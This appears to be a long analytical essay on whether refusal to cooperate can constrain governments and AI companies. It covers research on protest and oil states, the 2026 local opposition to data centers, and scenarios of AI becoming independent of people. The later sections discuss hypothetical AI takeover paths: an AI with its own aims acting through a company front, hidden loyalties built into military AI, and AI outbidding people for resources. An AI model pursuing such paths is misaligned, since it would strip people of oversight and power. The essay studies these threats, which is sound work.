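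Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalization. That might be because riots frighten governments, or because people riot when a government already looks weak.

Small failures are also easy to miss. A government can arrest a peaceful movement's organizers before 1,000 people have joined, whereas a few hundred guerrillas attract attention. Suppose historians know of 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which 53 succeeded, but another 25 failed before anyone counted them. The true success rate would be 42 percent rather than 53. Governments that do not need their people may find it easiest to stop movements early, and the data would then leave out the failures that matter most here.

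None of these datasets records how much a ruler depended on the people who refused, so a demonstration by 100,000 pensioners could look much the same in them as a strike by 100,000 power workers.

### Campaigns with organized labor

Studies of who took part come closer to measuring how much rulers depend on the people. Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2018), in *Striking It Free?*, found that campaigns were more likely to succeed if organized labor joined them. Unions can stop production as well as hold mass protests. They also have branches, dues and experience of sustaining strikes, which a newly formed crowd lacks.

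In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on the social background of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements led mainly by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely than others to bring about democracy, and the evidence was stronger for industrial workers. They measured whether a country became more democratic, so a movement that replaced one dictator with another would not count as a success, even if that was its goal.

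Both findings fit the idea that it helps to control something the ruler needs, but they do not prove it. Unions may wait until a government is already failing before they join, and countries with many industrial workers also tend to have better schools, larger cities and more newspapers. Researchers can adjust for some but not all of these differences. The studies also do not compare strikes by easily replaceable workers with strikes by workers who are hard to replace, which would be a more convincing test.

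### Governments that live on oil

In a 1970 essay on Iran, *The Patterns and Problems of Economic Development in Rentier States*, the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy defined a rentier state as one that regularly receives substantial income from abroad for something like oil. Oil production employed few Iranians and had little to do with the rest of the economy, so the government could spend heavily without taxing its people heavily, and was under less pressure to listen to them.

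Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found evidence for three explanations: oil governments could keep taxes low and buy support, they could pay for larger security forces, and their people were less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to encourage political organization.

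Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to comparing different countries. Saudi Arabia has much more oil than Denmark and, unlike Denmark, is not a democracy, but it was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. They instead compared each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. If oil sustained autocracy, rising oil income should have made a country less democratic or slowed its move toward democracy. They found no such pattern, and in some of their results higher oil income was associated with more democracy.

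Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980 but not before. Before the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit, as Anglo-Iranian had. After governments nationalized their oil and prices rose, rulers had far more money to spend. This seems the most plausible reading, since oil can free a ruler from taxpayers only if he gets the money. But the evidence comes from a few decades and from countries that are mostly in the Middle East and alike in many other ways.

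Iran also shows the limits of the argument. Nine years after Mahdavy's essay, the shah lost his throne despite having more oil income than any Iranian ruler before him. Oil had reduced his dependence on millions of taxpayers but made him more dependent on some tens of thousands of oil workers. Writers who compare income from AI with income from oil usually focus on the taxpayers, but a ruler whose income comes from one industry also depends on the people who run it.

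### Why no ruler needed nobody

In both the cases and the statistics, refusal works better against a government that relies on the people refusing. Organized workers seem to improve a campaign's chances, and in Iran they controlled the state's income. Nonviolent campaigns have had little advantage against occupiers, and Beit Sahour's taxes did not matter to Israel's budget.

These cases fit less well with Chenoweth and Stephan's emphasis on the number of participants. Fewer than 40,000 strikers cut most of Iran's oil output, while Israel withstood an uprising that involved a large part of the Palestinian population. Numbers probably matter most when people are trying to win over soldiers or fill the streets, and less when a small group can stop something vital. Mass protest also protected the oil workers, because an army busy in Tehran had fewer men to spare for the refineries.

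In each of these cases, the stronger party replaced people with other people. Anglo-Iranian relied on drillers in Kuwait, American officials and tanker crews. Israel relied on Thai farmhands, Romanian builders, and its own soldiers and taxpayers. Settlers who wanted nothing from the people they drove out still needed one another to farm the land and fight for it. Any of these people could have refused too, and some did. For example, many Israeli reservists refused to serve in the territories during the first intifada.

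Every ruler until now has needed some people's cooperation, because only people could guard a palace or pump oil. The historical record therefore covers only governments that needed fewer people or different people, which correspond to values of θ below 1 in Mohseni's model. The statistics suggest that people lose influence as rulers depend on them less, but they cannot show whether the loss would continue at the same rate, or whether the last few people a ruler needed would become more powerful, as Iran's oil workers did.

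## What today's AI economy needs from people, and what happened when they refused

AI companies depend on many people who do not work for them. Engineers in Taiwan make most of their best chips, electricians wire their buildings, and town councils decide whether they can build. In 2026 some of these people refused to cooperate. Most of the refusals came from people living near planned data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI systems run on.

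### What AI companies cannot yet supply themselves

The replacement times in this table are rough.

| What they need | Who supplies it | How quickly they could replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and memory | A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Several years |
| Electricity | Usually one grid operator in each area | A year or more, by moving or by building a power plant |
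| Construction | Electricians, pipefitters and other trades | Years to train new workers, though existing ones travel |
| Research and engineering | Specialists who could often work for a rival | Months for most, longer for a few |
| Labeling and rating data | Contractors in many countries | Days or weeks for routine work |
| Payment | Consumers and businesses | Slowly, if many left at once |
| Investment | Shareholders, lenders and the companies' older businesses | Quickly in good times, hardly at all in a panic |
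| Permission to build | Councils, regulators and voters | Months or years, by trying another place |

Chips come closest to being a chokepoint. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced ones, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But these companies earn a great deal from AI and have little reason to stop supplying it. Governments have been more willing to refuse. The United States, for instance, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

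Grid operators have far more requests for electricity than they can meet. By August 2026, large users in Texas had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state grid's record demand. About 90 percent of those requests were for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

AI development has plenty of money so far. The largest American technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Some of that money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so investors who lost faith in AI could not cut off all of it.

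AI use is also still growing. Adobe forecast that AI tools would send 159 percent more visits to American shopping sites on Thanksgiving Day than a year earlier. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) sets that forecast beside polls showing that most voters oppose data centers near them. Iran's smokers gave up tobacco altogether in 1891, but people who boycott one chatbot can switch to another, a problem that the 2026 campaigns against chatbots had to contend with. Switching can hurt one company badly while leaving the industry with the same number of customers, and perhaps the same data centers.

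The people who label images and rate chatbots' answers probably have the least leverage, because a contractor can usually find others to do routine work. Many work for contractors in low-wage countries, and one in Kenya paid some of the people labeling text for OpenAI less than $2 an hour in 2021 and 2022. Doctors and programmers who write difficult test questions are scarcer and can charge more.

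### How much of the research AI does

Research staff at AI companies would have a strong bargaining position if the companies could not develop new models without them. The companies publish their own estimates of how much of their research is done by AI, but these can be misleading about how much they still need their staff.

Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps and an AI system does nine of them. The company running the project could truthfully report that AI does 90 percent of the work. But if the people who do the remaining step walked out and nobody else could do it, the project would stop. In Mohseni's model, the AI's independence (θ) would be close to 0 during the walkout, rather than 0.9.

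The company would also need far fewer people, so it could more easily afford to pay them to stay. Staff could therefore have a lot of power or very little at the same percentage. It would be more useful to measure how often an AI system gets stuck on a long task without human help, and how quickly someone new could provide that help. A company measuring its own systems also chooses which tasks to include and what counts as help, and its interest in selling its product could bias those choices.

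### How many data centers local opposition stopped

Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counts more than 300 local bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually meant to give officials time to write rules or negotiate benefits. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that by September, governments had begun to adopt restrictions before any developer had proposed a project.

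Several groups have tried to add up the effects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a count by the research firm Relae for the third, which Heatmap also covers.

| Tracker | Months of 2026 | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
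|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Canceled after sustained local opposition | Not given | About $130 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the same three months is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because developers disclose planned spending for only about 60 percent of projects. But some of the projects it counts might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers. Developers also sometimes apply in several places to build a single data center, so each canceled application can look like a lost data center.

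Heatmap's total for the first nine months of the year is at least $260 billion. Spending on a large project runs over several years, so that total shouldn't be subtracted from the $800 billion that technology companies expected to spend in 2026. Even so, Heatmap estimates that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, a far better record than most of the boycotts in China had.

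Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects. Councils and other authorities formally denied seven, and zoning bans ended four. Developers withdrew the other five. A council only has to vote no to stop a project. It doesn't have to persuade anyone to strike or go without anything, and its own running costs stay the same.

### The site Amazon gave up

Loudoun County in northern Virginia has more to lose than most places by refusing data centers. Its about 233 data center buildings produced about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly 39 percent of the county's budget. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) cites Fortune for these figures and also relays a Washington Post report on what happened in the county in October.

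Amazon had paid $427 million for a former university campus in the county and filed plans for four data center buildings. Residents objected, and county officials disputed whether the zoning allowed the project. Amazon agreed never to build data centers on the land. It will instead build housing and shops on most of the site, and give the county 25 acres and $5 million for its housing fund.

The county could refuse because it did not depend on this project. It kept the tax from its existing buildings and gave up only the revenue from four more. Amazon had reason to avoid a lawsuit with a county where it says it has invested more than $63 billion. A poor county with no data centers might find it much harder to turn down its first data center, and a company with nothing else in the area might be more willing to sue.

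### Texas withholds its grid

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until they had audited all of them. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, postponed a study that would have determined how much power the first group of projects could get. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to hold back its permits.

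Texas's utility commission had earlier asked 377 companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had answered, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once companies had to answer to get a connection, 95 percent of the projects in the audit did, as KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports. The state got its information within months by withholding something the companies needed.

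The public has seen little of this information. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and by 3 December the developers of only six had indicated they might agree. Publication was optional, so the companies lost nothing by refusing.

The pause also had gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers that it might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or to off-grid data centers that generated all their own power. While the permit pause was in force, two campaign groups noticed that the environmental agency was still approving some construction permits. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

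Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data centers until the legislature passed new laws. Two weeks later, before the audit was finished, the agency resumed normal reviews. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a Politico report that the agency had already given SpaceX an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data center. Hinojosa takes office in January, so developers have about two months to get permits under Abbott.

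Not all of the 474 gigawatts was real demand. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, quotes the head of the utility commission as saying in June that much of it would never come to Texas. Kern finds that the projects being built tend to have a customer and their own power supply, including a Microsoft data center that will run on power from a Chevron plant with no connection to the grid. The pause therefore had the most effect on the projects least likely to be built. It also gave the other projects another reason to stop relying on the grid, which would leave Texas with less to withhold next time.

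### The midterm elections

On the day Abbott lost, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and voted against the industry on 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers counted more measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm's count of 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

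Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the successful measures as bans or as halts to all planned facilities. The National Law Review's lawyers read many of them more narrowly. Some apply only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, others last only 180 days, and state law often protects already approved projects. A few were advisory, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

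Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that about 266,000 people voted on these measures and 77 percent of them supported restrictions. Those voters are a small part of the American electorate, and towns that put a measure on the ballot were probably more hostile to data centers than average. But in the AP's national voter survey, a similar share, about three in four, opposed a new data center in their own community.

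The elections for higher office may matter more. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. About a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 is in Texas. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The issue seemed less important in polls that offered others for comparison. Wisconsin voters, for example, strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

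Industry spending does not seem to have helped much. A group that opposes data centers told Mother Jones that companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, AI companies could not easily win over voters by spending money, although they could still bargain with elected officials.

### Protests in Europe

A coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres announced protests for 6 and 7 November. Its map showed 85 places in 16 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026). Afterwards its website listed actions in 13 countries, according to News.at's *Protest gegen Rechenzentren in 13 Ländern* (2026).

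The most disruptive protest was in Amsterdam, where more than 100 people entered the site of a data center that Microsoft plans to rent. Some climbed a crane and let off flares. The police began clearing the site that afternoon (Los Angeles Times, *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, 2026) and reportedly detained between 150 and 200 people (Mint, *Microsoft's $1 billion Amsterdam data centre project faces protests*). Other gatherings were smaller, with about 100 people outside the Polish parliament and a dozen at a data center near Berlin.

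The protesters in Amsterdam halted work on the project for about a day. They supplied nothing to it, so they could only get in its way, and the police could remove them. In Finland, a regulator did much more by ordering a Google subsidiary to stop building at two sites until it had completed an environmental assessment, according to The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust... (& Another One...)*.

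Protest can still lead to decisions of that kind. Residents of one Seoul district had been protesting for 172 days by mid-August. In July, officials announced that new data centers would need the consent of most people living within 200 meters, according to The News' *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. Denmark has slowed new grid connections because applicants have asked for more than eight times the country's peak electricity demand, though that seems to have more to do with its grid than with protesters.

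European governments also want more data centers. In June the European Commission proposed a law to at least triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years and speed up permits. The coalition is asking governments to reverse this new policy by immediately halting large data centers.

### Amazon's engineers go to the city council

In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter about the company's rush into AI. Business Today's *'Our jobs and the Earth are at risk'* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted clean energy for all data centers and a group of non-managers with a say in whether and how their teams used AI. More than 2,400 employees of Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft supported them.

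The group behind the letter, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, then turned to local politics. Several Amazon employees spoke at a hearing in Seattle, where four developers had approached the local utility about five large data centers. Two of the developers had withdrawn before the hearing because of local opposition. One engineer told the council that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year after cutting about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, according to People Matters' *Amazon workers question $200 billion AI push*.

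The council voted unanimously on 9 June 2026 to stop new data centers for a year, as t3n's *Amazon ermittelt gegen Mitarbeiter, weil sie sich gegen KI-Rechenzentren ausgesprochen haben* (2026) reports. Three of the Amazon employees who spoke against data centers later complained to the city's civil rights office that the company had investigated them and threatened to fire them.

The employees' testimony may have helped, but the council had the power to stop the projects and would probably have done so anyway. The employees did not withhold any work. The Financial Times reported in November that their group had more than 1,000 members, while Amazon has about 50,000 office workers in Seattle alone. Even if every member worked there, they would be about 2 percent of that staff, and Amazon had just shown it was willing to lose many more people than that.

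Amazon has made some concessions but has not slowed its building program. The head of its cloud business promised more than $1 billion over five years for communities near its data centers, and the company said it would stop asking local officials to sign secrecy agreements. Amazon operates more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, so a year without new ones in Seattle makes little difference to the company.

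The same employees had more success with a walkout in 2019, when Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, responded with a public climate pledge. The labor market for programmers was much better then. One employee told the Financial Times that the work now felt like training the technology that would replace them. People who expect their employer to need them less each year have a reason to act soon, but also a reason to fear losing their jobs.

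### Writers, actors and dockworkers

Other workers have gone on strike partly over AI or automation since 2023. Most worked for companies that wanted to use the technology rather than companies that made it.

Hollywood's film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended their strike, studios cannot credit an AI system as a writer or require a writer to use one, and they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. Actors struck for 118 days the same year. Their contract requires a performer's consent, and usually payment, before a studio can make a digital copy of that performer.

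Both contracts made it harder for studios to use AI to pay existing workers less, though neither prevented studios from using AI. The unions could win this much because they covered nearly all the experienced writers and actors the big studios wanted, and because no AI system in 2023 could write or perform a series that audiences would watch. Both unions also wanted better pay from streaming, so AI was only part of the reason they stayed on strike for so long.

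Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for only three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, and the two sides reached a deal on automation early in 2025, shortly before a second strike could begin. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment but lets employers bring in machines that people still operate, with job protections.

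Like the boatmen of Jaffa in 1908, the dockworkers could leave expensive ships idle. They used this advantage to delay their replacement, which few other groups have managed. But some ports in Asia and Europe already run cranes without operators on board, so American employers know the machines exist. When the contract expires, the union will have to win the same protection again.

### Construction unions and the people next door

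Construction unions have generally welcomed data centers, because building a large one can employ hundreds or thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers. Residents have to live with the finished building, its noise and perhaps higher electricity bills.

Far fewer people work at a data center once it is finished than during construction. Representatives of the software company Oracle have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at a campus in Abilene, Texas, but The Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100, according to Kern. Six of the campus's eight buildings were ready by September 2026.

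Construction workers therefore have the most leverage before a data center opens, which is also when they most want to keep working. If they and the neighbors refused together, a developer would have trouble finding either a site or a crew. But the unions often argue for the projects that the neighbors are trying to stop. Emerson would see this as a coalition that failed to form. AI companies don't have to do much to prevent such a coalition, since the two groups want different things.

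### Which refusals stopped something

Most of these refusals delayed a project or raised its price.

| Refusal | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, 2026 | Data centers on one site, permanently | More than 200 existing buildings |
| Seattle, 2026 | New data centers for a year | Amazon's building elsewhere |
| Texas, 2026 | Grid connections, and for about two months most permits | Projects with their own power |
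| Finland, 2026 | Two sites, until an assessment | Google's other sites |
| Amsterdam, 2026 | Work for about a day | The project |
| American dockworkers, 2024–25 | Fully automated equipment until 2030 | Machines with operators |

It is hard to prove that a project moved because somebody refused it. Sunnucks notes in *Data center diaspora* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a $15 billion data center program in Malaysia the day after the midterms. A program that size takes more than a day to plan, so the vote cannot have caused it, though Alphabet may have seen the opposition coming. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing also mentions looking abroad to avoid having too many data centers in one country.

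Companies are likely to try other American states first, along with federal land and sites with their own power. A consultant quoted by Sunnucks expects the computers that answer American users' questions to stay fairly near those users, while the computers that train new models can go almost anywhere. If so, a town has more influence over the everyday use of AI than over the development of new models.

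Moving a data center project elsewhere still takes time. Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could delay as many as 45 percent of planned American data centers. A company that loses a year may fall behind a rival, which is one reason Amazon and others now offer communities money. But the delay helps owners of existing data centers. The National Law Review's lawyers expect them to face less competition and charge higher rents. Chinese manufacturers gained in a similar way when their neighbors boycotted Japanese goods.

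To stop companies from moving elsewhere, opponents would have to refuse in most of the suitable places at once. Refusals spread from a few towns to hundreds in 2026, a step in that direction. But each town decides for itself, and a town that agrees after the others have refused can ask for more money. Kump argues that data centers will end up wherever people can't refuse them.

### Companies run by people, and AI with aims of its own

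The executives who gave in during these disputes had concerns that an AI system with its own aims might not share. Amazon cares about its reputation in Loudoun County, its customers' opinions and the next election, and it expects courts to enforce whatever it signs. Amazon's decision to give up a site worth hundreds of millions of dollars is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would do the same.

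The physical needs would be more alike, and for now people would still supply them. An AI system pursuing its own aims would probably rely on a company to sign leases and apply for permits, and the company's managers might believe they were making the decisions. Neighbors could refuse the building, as they do now, even if they didn't know what it was for.

These disputes are better evidence about the people who refuse, since they would be people in either case. In 2026 they organized quickly and won votes in places with different politics. They mostly objected to water use, noise and electricity bills, which an AI company can reduce or pay for. Each group also tended to refuse what affected it directly, so a developer with money and patience could deal with each group separately.

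None of them turned off a data center that was already running, and few tried to. The European coalition says it does not want to close existing ones. A 2025 Texas law does require new large electricity users, including data centers, to accept being cut off during a grid emergency. But legislators wrote it to prevent blackouts, and it would do little to a data center with its own power plant.

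## Scenarios of AI that needs few people

The refusals of 2026 had some effect because AI companies needed land, electricity and permits that other people controlled. If AI systems took over most of the work of running an economy, including building more AI, people would have less to withhold. Writers disagree about how soon this could happen and whether it would leave people worse off.

### Institutions that look after people because they need them

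*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that people influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also without trying, because governments and companies need people to run. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights. A company that needs customers has a reason to make things they want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor.

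AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Strikers lose leverage when an employer can run AI systems instead, and boycotts hurt less when households do a smaller share of the buying. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can neglect workers. If it also automates its police and army, it no longer has to worry about officers refusing orders. Better surveillance would also help it stop protests before they grew.

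This could happen without any AI system planning it. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human soldiers may fear a neighbor that has replaced them. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. The Ankara government could redirect the debt council's taxes in 1920 because the council's clerks already knew how to collect them. A country that let such knowledge lapse would find it much harder to do without its AI systems.

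Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on public payments, but have little say over how the economy uses its resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials, and many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is growing. In his main results, Mohseni compares people's payoff with what they had before AI. By that measure, only absolute disempowerment would be a loss, and a rich population with no power would have done well.

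Public payments could prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes for the money they live on.

### AI income and oil income

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison with oil states in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies look after people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced labor would remove the financial reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that earned nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

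Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from company taxes rose to levels like these, governments would be starting to depend on AI for their revenue.

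But oil income does not determine how a ruler treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocrat throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, early deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *The Intelligence Curse* takes this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as the sultan of Oman did, even if they don't need their subjects' taxes.

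Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work for long against a ruler with advanced AI. Surveillance could detect a revolt early, drones could defeat it, and a ruler who had made concessions could withdraw them once he felt safe. They find more hope in the example of Norway, which was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil and has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen. The example is encouraging, but Norway's government still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, so it does not show how a government would treat people it did not need.

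### Soldiers and officials who might refuse

A coup needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep working for the new ruler. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need in three ways. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopted. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

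Refusals inside the state mattered a great deal in the earlier cases. Soldiers deserted the shah in 1979, and in 1922 General Harington helped keep Britain out of a war by withholding an ultimatum that a machine built to carry out cabinet orders would have delivered.

A machine could also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript if its makers designed it to do so and outsiders could check that it did. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules and audits for this purpose, and they want several parties to have access to the most capable systems. An automated army could therefore still refuse some orders, but whoever designs and checks the machines would decide which ones.

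### What AI would have to do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes testing for complete independence by asking whether AI systems could survive and keep increasing in number if every human died. Machines would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. They would also have to run power plants, repair whatever broke and build the robots that did all this work.

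Somebody would still have to put an AI able to do these jobs in charge of real mines and factories, and people might choose to keep doing part of the work themselves. If people opposed it, the AI would also have to guard its power plants and supply routes, because even an AI that could make everything it needed could lose much of it in a conflict.

Cotra describes stages in AI's path to independence from people in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much output an industry would lose without people. Farms today would lose all of it, because their machines need people to run them. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce any output at all. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a good program.

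In Mohseni's model, the AI's independence (θ) rises above 0 at adequacy and reaches 1 at about supremacy. Parity does not correspond to any particular θ, because it is only a comparison of two losses. An industry could pass parity and still stop completely if its people left.

Cotra thinks AI research could reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it has not already, and supremacy perhaps three years after that. She expects AI production, meaning the chips, power plants and everything else AI runs on, to follow once people have built enough robots and put AI in enough places.

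### How fast machines could close the loop

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give answers that are decades apart. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks poor control software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks the robots' hands, batteries and durability also leave them far behind the human body. He points to a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well when he visited six years earlier but were still not everywhere.

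In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and uses American government tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. A country today has little reason to build factories it cannot staff, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. If it could also manufacture workers, it could put far more of its output into new factories, power plants and robots.

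By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. But it would save only about $5,000 a week, so a $5,000 repair every week would cancel the savings. Lee considers repair costs one of the two main obstacles.

*The Industrial Explosion* also tries to estimate how quickly robots could multiply by building one another. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looks at the slower period before that. Factories produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world makes enough of the precision gears used in their joints to support about 500,000 a year. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is not a constraint, or more than two years in most Western countries.

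*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is more skeptical. Its author spent more than three years building AI for chip factories and expects only a small increase in output over the next few years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived immediately.

| Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not within 10 years | AI automates physical work and software together |
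| Lee | Less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years; median 50 years | Hardware, repair and scaling up stay slow |
| Binder | Output doubles about once a year after full automation | AGI exists; production methods of 2017 |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | Robot numbers double in about a year at first, compared with six years recently | Robots build robots; plentiful AI thinking |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030; 5–10 million plausible | Demand surges at the end of 2027; people run the factories |
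| *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* | Chip output grows 8.4–9.1 percent a year instead of 7 percent | Next two to three years only |

These estimates cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Binder says today's systems are not close to AGI and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Even after it arrives, he expects total output to take several years to double for the first time and electricity generation to take about four. At 10 million humanoid robots a year, replacing a billion manual workers one for one would take a century. AI could become independent of people soon only if robot production kept growing fast or if the AI needed a much smaller economy than today's.

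### The last people AI would need

Chip factories are already almost fully automated. According to Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, a silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps without anyone handling it. But people still maintain the machines. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks, because so much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on such knowledge and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

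In one scenario Cotra raises, about a thousand unskilled people keep a population of AI systems going by wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI tells them. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, spread across places such as a mine in Chile. Either group could in principle stop the AI by refusing together, but billions of other people could do the same unskilled work, so refusal would succeed only if almost all of them refused too. The chip technicians Lee describes would have much more leverage, because very few people could replace them.

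In one reply to skeptics, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a good argument about growth, but production would still stop if everyone refused the remaining task. The people doing it would have difficulty using that leverage, though, because there would be about twenty times as many workers as jobs.

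### The four routes against AI

| Route | What people withheld or imposed in the past | If AI partly depends on people | If AI needs nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotts and strikes | Purchases, port work, oil | Repairs, chip making, power and purchases; can work if the people needed act together | Fails |
| Tax refusal and smuggling | Revenue and public order | Household taxes; probably fails early | Fails |
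| Mobilization and repudiation | Legal recognition, officials' obedience and a peaceful place to trade | Permits, property rights, chips and electricity; best chance of success | Fails unless the AI obeys the law anyway |
| War | Damage, or the loss of an ally | Damage, and refusals by people on the AI's side; might work at great cost | Fails unless the damage is large compared with what the AI can produce |

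Boycotts would probably lose force before strikes did, because AI companies could come to sell mostly to one another while they still needed people to repair things. Binder expects factories to hire more people during the first rush to build robots, which might strengthen workers' bargaining position for a time.

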